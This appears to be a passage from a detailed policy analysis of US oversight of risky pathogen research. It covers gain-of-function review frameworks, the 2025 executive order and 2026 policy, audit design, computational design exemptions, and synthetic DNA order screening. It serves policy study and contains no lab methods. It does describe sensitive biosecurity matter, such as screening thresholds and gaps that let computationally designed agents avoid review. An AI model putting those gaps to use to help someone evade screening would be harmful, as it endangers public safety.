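Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. HHS and CDC staff accepted that the phrase was subjective and that more clarity would help. NIH staff told GAO that the criteria were well defined, but NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute had written its own guidance advising staff to refer doubtful proposals. GAO recommended a written standard. Drafting one would not have been difficult, because the intelligence agencies already had a probability scale, which RAND later borrowed. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and it had not adopted a standard by December 2025.

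The framework also let the HHS group review only proposals that a funding agency sent it. The agency had already decided that these proposals were worth considering for funding.

### What the health department disclosed

Outsiders could not easily check HHS's reviews, because the department did not publish its reviewers' names or qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold reviewers' names, but not their fields of expertise, such as virology or biosafety engineering. NIH already publishes how it selects its ordinary grant reviewers and what it expects of them.

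GAO reviewed the subject again in January 2026 and found that HHS agencies had reasonable procedures for assessing risk and published some results, including short accounts of the four P3CO projects. But they kept other information within the government. In December 2024, for instance, they sent the White House a report on the dual-use projects they supported, the risks they had found and the measures in place to reduce them, but published no equivalent. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list, a figure not previously public.

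FDA officials said they did not publish more because nobody required them to. CDC officials and the HHS office that coordinates P3CO reviews supported releasing totals, such as how many proposals agencies turned down because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

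The Congressional Research Service points out that publishing reviews in full could reveal hazardous methods, let competitors take ideas from a proposal and damage the reputation of researchers whose projects fail. None of these objections applies to a yearly table of how many proposals were received, referred, changed and refused. Such a table would give an attacker almost no useful information, and it would have shown much sooner that fewer than one project a year was being reviewed under P3CO.

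### Too weak and too heavy

People who think the rules were too weak point to these numbers and to the agencies' conflict of interest. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026), Redfield, a former CDC director, and Moffit want an independent commission, instead of NIH, to have the final say over grants for risky research. A bipartisan bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create such a board and let it block federal funding.

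That would still leave out research that gets no federal money. A consulting firm estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nobody knows how much of this work enhances potential pandemic pathogens, and White House officials could not tell GAO when it asked.

Others think the rules were already too burdensome. Projects could face several reviews at once, and two of the first three P3CO proposals also came under both the DURC policies and the select agent rules. Institutions had to pay for much of this themselves. Opponents of stricter rules warn that scientists may move their work to countries with looser ones, and that the United States would then lose expertise without anyone being safer. Gillum and colleagues report that practitioners who studied the 2024 policy found it long, repetitive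 and hard to explain to researchers, and could not tell from it what inspections would involve.

Much of the disagreement is about whether this research produces benefits that safer work could not. Supporters say that only a direct experiment can prove that a natural virus can acquire pandemic potential, and that knowing this helps with surveillance and vaccines. Critics reply that a mutation found in a laboratory may never appear in nature, and that drugs and vaccines come from studying viruses that occur in nature. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Because GAO chose experts with a range of views, the even split is weak evidence of how opinion divides in the field, but it does show that well-informed people disagree about a basic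 factual question.

The evidence on accidents is no better. None of the publications GAO reviewed definitively linked an illness or outbreak to this research, though some raised the possibility that COVID-19 came from it. The United States has no single record of laboratory incidents, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there have been none.

The two complaints are compatible, because a university working on a listed agent might face three overlapping reviews while a company enhancing an unlisted virus might face none. Loosening the rules for everyone would leave that gap open, and adding another review for the same laboratories would increase their burden without closing it. Snyder and colleagues estimate that even if 50 institutions each began a new project with potential pandemic pathogens every year, the projects would make up less than 0.1% of NIH's annual awards.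 A strict review of that research would therefore affect few scientists directly, as long as its definition stayed narrow enough for the rest to know that they were exempt.

The definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers more research than the definition used for pandemic pathogen review. Snyder and colleagues cite a machine-learning search which found that, of 159,000 papers on pathogens from 2000 to 2022, about 7,000 (4.4%) probably involved changing how risky a pathogen was. Some of those changes made the pathogen safer. With a longer list of agents, like the one in the 2024 policy, far more ordinary laboratories would probably go through DURC review than through pandemic pathogen review.

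### A proposal for an independent authority

Snyder and colleagues propose a single independent agency to address both the gaps and the burden. They count at least eight federal programmes that share responsibility for safe and secure biological research, with no one clearly in charge. Congress and the president would replace this arrangement with the new agency, which would report to the president and wouldn't fund or conduct the research it oversees, except for studies of safety. Its rules would apply to all research in the United States, whoever funded it. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024) made a similar proposal in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* and noted that covering privately funded work would need legislation.

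A panel inside the new authority would review all research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, so funding agencies would no longer make those decisions. Institutions would normally review their own dual-use research of concern (DURC), but could ask the authority to review it instead. The authority could comment on institutions' decisions and would overrule them only in extreme cases. It would publish as much of its reasoning as security and privacy allowed, and researchers could appeal to a board that included outside experts. Few of the other frameworks for reviewing research give researchers a clear right of appeal.

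The proposal also revives the advice service that the NSABB was supposed to provide. A laboratory with an unfamiliar problem could ask the authority what to do and would have legal protection if it followed the answer. The advisers would work separately from the regulators, since researchers may not ask for help if they think it will lead to an inspection. Rules could be applied more consistently, because two institutions with the same question would get the same answer. Advisers could also respond to a new technique long before officials finish rewriting a policy. But if the answers stayed private, they would gradually become a second set of rules that outsiders couldn't see. Snyder and colleagues would have the authority publish the lessons it learned, which it would need to do promptly.

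A separate board would collect reports of accidents and near misses. People who reported honest mistakes would not be penalized, but this protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. In *Trust, but Verify*, Snyder and colleagues call this a "just culture" and take the idea from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration treats most unintentional errors as problems to fix and reserves punishment for serious or repeated violations. Canada's biosafety regulator takes a similar approach. NIH's 2026 draft policy includes a smaller version of the idea, a confidential centre for near misses.

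Aviation incident reporting is a useful model for accidents but a less convincing one for misuse, because nobody who misuses a published result will report it. Reports could still show that a committee had missed a project or that researchers had found something more hazardous than they expected. Such reports would probably be the best evidence of whether a review trigger such as "reasonably anticipated" works.

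Five people with experience in biosecurity policy developed the plan and consulted more than 30 experts. Several biosafety and biosecurity professionals were enthusiastic, but some life scientists feared that any new system would slow research. Snyder and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on whether many current requirements work, and that the burdens of some may outweigh their benefits. They propose that the authority fund studies of what causes common accidents and which precautions prevent them. Existing agencies could begin funding these studies without waiting for Congress to create a new agency.

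## The 2025 executive order and the 2026 US policy on high-risk research

The White House can change the conditions on federal research money without Congress, and it did so on 5 May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order came out a day before the 2024 dual-use policy was due to take effect. It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, 120 days to revise or replace that policy. OSTP approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

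In the meantime, agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The outcomes came almost unchanged from the 2012 dual-use policy, but there they had prompted a review, after which a project could often continue with precautions, whereas the order made them grounds for stopping the work. The order contained no list of pathogens and didn't explain what counted as a significant consequence, so agencies had to decide how severe a consequence must be to qualify.

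In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed parts of the order but warned that it endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

### Suspensions without settled rules

Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, told grant holders to look for such work in their current projects, and withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no other agency had told institutions what to do by 9 May. Institutions had already drawn up plans and procedures for the 2024 policy. COGR, an association of research universities, had said that the policy "places substantial new burdens" on them. In July the Congressional Research Service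 (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) followed on 18 June. Institutions had until 30 June to review their portfolios and report anything that met the definition (Elliott, 2025). The Department of Agriculture issued a similar notice on 20 June, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. Twelve days is very little time for a large university to check every project against a new definition, especially one that leaves an important term open.

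In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Scientists don't usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. But experiments on drug resistance are common in tuberculosis research, and making a pathogen resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so whether such an experiment counted as "dangerous" depended on the undefined phrase.

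People who wanted stricter rules also disliked the list, because it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on it. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified" the order by not reporting them. That is possible, but a vague definition could also have produced a strange list even if staff had not resisted. According to the Treatment Action Group, NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for potential suspension in a letter to the White House. The number of awards that NIH thought might meet the definition therefore ranged from 40 to more than 200. This was not designed to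 test whether the definition gives repeatable results, and the two figures may reflect different levels of caution, but it is the closest thing to such a test so far, and the result is poor.

More suspensions came later. Brooke, a University of Illinois researcher, had chosen to study seasonal flu strains from about 15 years ago, partly because people had probably built up some immunity to them. HHS had not previously considered these viruses threatening enough to regulate strictly. Brooke learned on 25 November 2025 that the order covered the grant for this work, according to The Daily Illini's *UI researcher loses grant funding amid NIH shakeup* (2026). NIH also halted some projects that didn't use pathogens directly but studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

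The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. He said the arguments he had heard were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### What the new policy bans and what it reviews

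The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is 12 pages long and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It puts research into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Banned |
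| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, and could have the same consequences | Allowed after an independent body reviews it |
| Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other research abroad that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the funder assesses the risk |

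The rule in the first row is the biggest change. Earlier policies let agencies refuse or stop particular projects, and the 2014 pause was temporary. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the new rule as the first explicit prohibition.

The seven outcomes changed slightly between the 2012 and 2026 policies. The 2012 policy exempted research that weakens immunity or vaccination if it had a clinical or agricultural justification, but the 2026 policy removes that exemption. The ban on re-creating extinct agents now covers all of them, including the 1918 influenza virus, whereas the 2012 policy covered only those on its list. A footnote states that some research will help develop medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. However, the policy doesn't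 explain whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned group, and the definition doesn't mention benefits.

The boundary between banned and reviewable research is also unclear. Research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This improves on "reasonably anticipated", which HHS never defined under its 2017 framework. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the threshold for the ban. A 10% chance of creating a pandemic virus, for example, is surely non-trivial, but many people would call it substantial too. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the distinction between the two groups "ambiguous as written".

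The rules for risk mitigation plans make this worse. A project in the reviewable group needs such a plan before the independent body will consider it. Yet under the policy's definitions, the plan is not a way to allow potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Read literally, this would require a team to redesign its project until it no longer belonged in the reviewable group, leaving it unclear what the reviewers would be approving. The drafters probably meant, and should have written, that the plan must stop the work from turning into the banned kind.

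### One project under the 2024 and 2026 tests

Suppose a laboratory wants to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to one of several drugs used against it. The bacterium spreads slowly and isn't on the 2024 list of agents.

The 2024 policy would not have covered this project, because Category 1 required a listed agent and Category 2 required a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, which a slow-spreading, treatable bacterium is very unlikely to have. The laboratory would still have needed its ordinary biosafety approvals, but it could have answered the dual-use questions in a few minutes.

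The bacterium meets the first test in the 2026 policy because it is a "biological agent". The definition includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, and even those that spoil food, so this test excludes very little. The project meets the second test because it involves one of the seven outcomes: the laboratory is deliberately producing resistance to a useful drug.

The decision then depends on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. One committee might conclude that the policy doesn't apply, reasoning that other drugs still work and that an escaped strain would infect few people.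 Another might reason that a resistant strain could circulate for decades and cost a great deal to treat. Since the laboratory is seeking the outcome, that committee would have to put the project in the banned group rather than the reviewable one. Two careful committees could therefore agree on all the biology and still reach opposite results, one allowing the project without federal review and the other ruling out federal money.

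An institution in doubt would probably send the project to the independent body. This is a sensible use of the middle group, but a decision that used to take minutes would then take months.

Removing the list also has an advantage. A proposal like the EcoHealth Alliance's for bat coronaviruses, which did not receive extra review under the 2017 framework, would now fall within the policy if it had a non-trivial chance of giving a virus a new host and the consequences could be serious. HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* makes this case by contrasting a focus on consequences with "a limited list of pathogens". The contrast is a little overstated, since the 2017 framework and Category 2 of the 2024 policy had no list either. The shift to a risk-based approach mainly affects what used to be called dual-use research of concern, which is no longer a separate category.

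Agencies could keep that advantage and remove much of the disagreement by publishing worked examples in their guidance. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA exempt whole classes of routine experiments, and agencies could similarly name some kinds of tuberculosis and seasonal flu research they consider plainly outside the policy.

### Attestations and penalties

Anyone who applies for federal life sciences funding must first decide whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must confirm that it has evaluated the proposal and that the answer is correct. The official it designates as its contact for this research must also certify each application.

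If the answer is "maybe", the researcher works with the institutional review entity (IRE), whose members must have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the researcher applies for funding. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which may include cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and early disclosure to journals. The IRE then checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

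The duty continues after the grant begins. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This rule covers unexpected results that the researcher could not have disclosed in the application, and it resembles the pause that NTI recommends to funders.

After a violation, a researcher or institution can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Grant terms must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses, so a false attestation could be expensive even without a funding ban.

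A threat of this kind makes sense for lying, but the policy also allows penalties for failing to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research. Someone could therefore be punished for an honest mistake about an unclear definition. The "just culture" that Snyder and colleagues recommend would avoid this.

The penalties also give institutions a reason to be overcautious. An institution that fails to flag a dangerous project might lose five years of funding, while flagging a harmless one means paperwork and a delay. This will probably create a long queue at the independent body and leave fewer people willing to work on pathogens. Huxiu reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, feared scientists would avoid valuable research. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said researchers can't always predict the result of an experiment,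 which is why they do it.

### What a 25% audit could find

Each year, the independent body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers said the policy didn't apply. There is no minimum, so a year with no audits would comply.

If auditors checked the full 25% of attestations, an institution that submitted five wrong ones would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of having at least one selected. At 1%, the chance would be about 5%. The lower audit rate may be more realistic. Snyder and colleagues' estimates for pandemic pathogen research imply that NIH makes at least 50,000 awards a year, so if each came with a negative attestation, a 25% audit would mean at least 12,500 checks a year for NIH alone.

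Even a small audit could also show whether different people applying the policy reach the same conclusions, provided that auditors reassess cases without knowing the researchers' reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested this for earlier US dual-use rules. The body could publish how often its auditors disagreed with researchers and which terms caused the disagreement. A few hundred cases would probably be enough to show whether "non-trivial likelihood" means roughly the same thing to different people. The audit would need to include some positive attestations, because otherwise it would find projects that researchers wrongly left out but not those they flagged unnecessarily.

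OSTP and other agencies may also review some studies to check that different funders apply the policy consistently. This too is optional.

### How independent the review body is

Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer grade their own homework, as they had under the 2017 framework. This is partly true. One body will now serve the whole government, and agencies must send it researchers' attestations for proposals they are considering that may fall within the policy. But the funding agencies set up the body, its members include officials, and it only makes a recommendation, while the agency still makes the decision. The body is much less independent than Snyder and colleagues proposed.

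The body should finish each review within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, if a project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Nickels had described an argument over whether officials could bypass the process on security grounds. The expedited review looks like a compromise, since it speeds up the review of urgent projects without exempting them.

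The new body should be much more transparent than the HHS group was. The government must name the body's members, who will come from fields including microbiology, ethics, biosafety and law enforcement. The body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy doesn't address the threats against staff that HHS officials had described to GAO.

The executive order called for a public source of information about the programmes and awards that institutions report, including suspended ones where the law allows, but the policy doesn't appear to create one. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report relevant privately funded projects to their main federal funder every year, but the funder will treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate.

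The policy also does not ban privately funded work. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility later. The order gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation needed. In July 2026, the question was still assigned to a working group under the policy.

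### One standard in place of four

The government answers complaints about vagueness by arguing that the old rules were worse. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the change as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single, clear standard. It also says the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research.

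The single policy improves on years of overlapping reviews. Researchers now have one document to read and one federal review body to satisfy, although the select agent and export control rules still apply separately.

The claim that the standard is less subjective is much weaker, because the new policy drops the old list, which was the least subjective part of the old rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch's view is useful here because he has long argued for tighter controls. In 2024 he co-wrote an essay supporting that year's policy (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *New policy would boost oversight of risky research*, 2024). He was much less sure about its replacement, and said that the ways the government could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gronvall went further, telling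 Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research. The government denies that intention and the policy's text doesn't settle the question, but Lipsitch's criticism holds either way.

ASM also argues that banning whole areas of research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Segal told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Better laboratories would reduce accidents but do little to prevent the misuse of published results, so this proposal addresses only part of the case for a ban.

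### Research in other countries

The policy drops the list of pathogens but adds lists of foreign countries, institutions and people. As written, it bars agencies from funding any life sciences research in a country of concern, even a survey of garden birds. The executive order was narrower, targeting dangerous gain-of-function research and other work that could reasonably pose a threat. It gave China as an example of a country of concern. Funders can easily apply a list like this consistently, but they can't use it to judge whether a project is dangerous.

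For research in other countries, agency heads must ensure that the institution doing the work meets or exceeds US biosafety and biosecurity standards. This could exclude many partners if agencies apply it strictly. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that the US system was arguably the world's most rigorous for pathogen research, though she added that many governments had drawn on it (Wolinetz 2024). She was describing the policies that the new one replaced, so if she was right, many foreign institutions would fall short of even the old US rules.

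It is also unclear what agencies should compare. The United States relies heavily on grant conditions. Another country might have no ban on gain-of-function research but have a biosafety statute that, unlike American funding rules, covers private companies. The policy calls for a "risk-based method" without describing one, so two agencies could rate the same foreign laboratory differently.

### Deadlines after July 2026

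OSTP approved the policy on 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. Counting from the approval date gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance for institutions, and the list of countries and entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions' review committees, designated contacts and training, and the new terms in grants |

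These dates are open to interpretation. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release, which moves each deadline back by eight days, and *Science* also gave 26 October as the date for the review body. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period.

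It is not clear whether the government met the first two deadlines. In early September NIH was still reporting that the projects it had flagged in 2025 were paused, and by early December the government does not appear to have publicly announced the body's members or NIH's guidance. The January deadline has not arrived.

The delay matters most to the researchers whose projects NIH suspended. The suspension ends only when the guidance and the review body are both in place and NIH can process the flagged projects under the new policy. If the body received its first cases in early December 2026 and took the full 90 days, a project that stopped in July 2025 would restart in March 2027 at the earliest, after about 20 months. That is shorter than the more than three years that two influenza projects lost after the 2014 pause, but long enough for a laboratory to lose its staff.

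### The next revision

OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and update it as necessary, taking account of new technology and any problems with implementation. The first review is due by July 2030. Agencies must review the lists of foreign entities every year. They must also send the White House annual reports on the projects the independent body has reviewed, with any changes they recommend to the process.

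As written, this is close to the planned adaptation that McCray and colleagues describe, and much firmer than the earlier promises to update "as needed". The annual reports are probably the most useful part, because a funder that finds a definition unworkable can say so within a year.

But the policy doesn't state what evidence would show that it was working. Agencies could count how many harmless projects researchers flagged, how long reviews took, how many applicants withdrew and how often auditors disagreed with researchers. The policy doesn't require any of these figures, and the agencies' reports go to White House offices with no requirement to publish them. OSTP wrote the policy and will also review it.

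The schedule may not hold either. OSTP took more than three times as long to write this policy as the president had allowed, and HHS has repeatedly missed its deadline for the select agent list. A new president will also take office in January 2029, before the first review is due, and could replace the policy with another order, as happened to the 2024 policy in less than a year.

### Mirror organisms and work done on computers

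Mirror organisms are a good test of how quickly the rules can cover a new hazard. These mirror-image microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth, though nobody has made one. Scientists published a prominent warning about them in December 2024, and 19 months later the US government banned federal funding for creating them. The government took much longer to add SARS to the select agent list.

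The ban is a six-word footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". The drafters presumably needed it because creating an entirely new organism doesn't obviously enhance an existing one. The outcome-based approach helped here, since a list of known pathogens could hardly have included an organism that doesn't exist. But the drafters still had to name the hazard, which suggests that general wording about outcomes will not cover every new danger by itself.

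The footnote doesn't define a mirror organism or mention the steps towards one. Chemists already make mirror-image proteins, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Building the mirror-image machinery of a cell would be closer to making a mirror organism, and reviewers will have to decide at what point such work has the potential to create one. Some scientists consider any ban premature, according to Huxiu. Banning only the final step seems to do little harm, though, because it still allows the useful chemistry and nobody is close to taking that step. The ban's main weakness is that it applies only to federally funded research.

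The policy is much more permissive about computational research. It doesn't ban purely computational work, even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy sets no deadline for the group and doesn't require it to report or recommend anything. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration is also promoting AI for biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, which may help explain why the policy restricts computational research so little.

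There are good reasons for an exemption, since most computational biology is harmless, a design may not work, and a rule covering every protein model would affect a great many researchers. But the exemption fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which accepts that an "information hazard" can be a significant negative consequence and requires researchers to consider informational risks. A working design for a dangerous virus would be an information hazard even if it was produced on a computer.

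A narrower exemption could keep ordinary modelling exempt and still require review when a project aims to design an agent with one of the seven outcomes. Journals may not catch such projects, because the policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review of manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the current exemption, a federally funded team could therefore design such an agent and publish the design without the independent body seeing it. If someone with no federal grant then tried to build the agent, the funding rules would not apply to them, and the supplier who received their DNA order might be the first person able to object.

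## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. A laboratory can send a company a gene's sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule chemically. Before shipping it, a company that screens uses software to compare the string with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual method of payment. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews it. The company may then ship the order, ask for evidence of a legitimate use, or refuse the order and contact the FBI.

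Screening DNA orders is harder than looking up a name on the select agent list. Related organisms share many genes, so a harmless bacterium and a deadly one may have long stretches in common. Under the method the US government recommended in 2010, a company flagged a stretch only if it resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. Short stretches match harmless sequences more often, and every false alarm takes up an expert's time. The minimum length companies have to screen therefore matters, and people have argued about it since the first draft of the rules.

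### Voluntary guidance, 2010 to 2023

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later a *Guardian* reporter had a small fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, responded in December 2006 by recommending mandatory screening standards. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that complied. A group of officials from several agencies preferred voluntary guidance, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). They reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed, and that it wouldn't need a regulator.

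HHS published the guidance in October 2010. It covered only companies that sold double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes. These companies were to detect any stretch of 200 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) that best matched an organism or toxin on the select agent list or, for foreign orders, the export control list. HHS agreed with critics that 200 was arbitrary. The guidance left out oligonucleotides, which are short single strands, because they were harder to build a pathogen from and would have been much harder to screen. It also did not cover benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

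Some commenters wanted companies to look beyond the two lists. HHS declined because nobody could yet judge reliably from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous, and a National Academies study had reached the same conclusion that August. HHS also rejected a formal process for customers to appeal refused orders, since companies could already refuse orders for many reasons.

The industry updated its own rules sooner. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which several large suppliers founded in 2009, issued a new version of its screening protocol in 2017. By then its members shared a database of regulated pathogens drawn from several countries' lists, and the protocol required them to update it every year. The new version also allowed more flexible ways of matching sequences. In 2020 the consortium added a recommendation to screen large mixtures of oligonucleotides.

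Officials had chosen voluntary guidance because it would be easy to update, and HHS had promised to review it "on a regular basis", but the revised text came out in October 2023, 13 years after the original. The White House science office started a review in 2018, the year Canadian researchers published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Scientists had considered this infeasible for such a large virus. The review stalled after a few meetings. HHS restarted it in August 2020 and published a draft in April 2022.

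The 2023 guidance was much broader. It reduced the screening length from 200 to 50 nucleotides (single letters) and covered RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as double-stranded DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that sequences now counted as concerning if they contributed to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an unregulated organism. The guidance also asked makers of benchtop synthesis machines to check their customers and build in screening. According to the Federal Register (2023), the guidance was revised partly because laboratories could convert one type of nucleic acid into another, so there was no longer a good reason to treat them differently, and partly because benchtop machines had become more common.

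The new definition moved from a list-based trigger towards a risk-based one, a change that usually makes screening decisions less repeatable. Companies had already told HHS in 2020 that they were applying the old guidance inconsistently because the government kept no master list of sequences. Several commenters on the 2022 draft found the broader definition ambiguous. They wanted a central database, though some warned that publishing it could create an information hazard. HHS acknowledged that there might not yet be a complete database of the sequences it was asking companies to look for.

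### A condition of federal funding

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month, brought this advice closer to a requirement. It led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could qualify by stating that it complied.

The framework phased in the stricter technical rules. Companies would first check stretches of 200 nucleotides and could choose their own software, according to a compliance guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The length would drop to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. From then on, makers of benchtop machines would also have to build in screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

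OSTP also narrowed its definition of a sequence of concern after hearing from companies and researchers. Its April 2024 draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated agent, but the final version in September covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition reduced needless alarms about harmless genes in dangerous organisms, but it required someone to decide what each gene did. Suppliers would try to add sequences from unregulated organisms to their screening in 2026.

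| Rules | Force | Length | What counts as concerning | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Voluntary | 200 | Sequences that best match a listed agent | Not covered |
| 2023 | Voluntary | 50 | Anything that contributes to disease or toxicity | Makers check buyers and build in screening |
| 2024 | Funding condition | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | Harmful genes from listed agents, with others to follow | Makers check buyers, then build in screening from October 2026 |
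| 2026 | Funding condition, with outside checks and penalties | 50 | Sequences identified by a federal list and algorithm | New machines refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |

Announcing the stricter rules two years ahead was a sensible way to revise a framework, because companies could prepare for a known date. Verification was the weak point. The Biden order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test screening, but neither had produced the required materials when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Laboratories therefore had to rely on what suppliers said about themselves.

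### A 90-day deadline that took 549 days

The purchasing requirement took effect on 26 April 2025, more than 18 years after the NSABB proposed one. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version.

In June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), its signatories included life scientists, national security experts, former White House officials and executives of several leading AI companies. On 24 June Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OSTP's director that over 400 days had passed since the executive order, yet it was "unclear if a revised or new framework has been developed". He asked for an answer by 17 July.

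The status of the old framework was also unclear. The order it was issued under was no longer in force, and a later order had called for the framework to be replaced. Yet ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still described the purchasing requirement, below a notice that a new version was coming. Many suppliers seem to have treated the 2024 text as the default. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* said the company would update its statement if the framework changed. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* said customers should expect stricter screening of oligonucleotides from October 2026, as the old timetable required.

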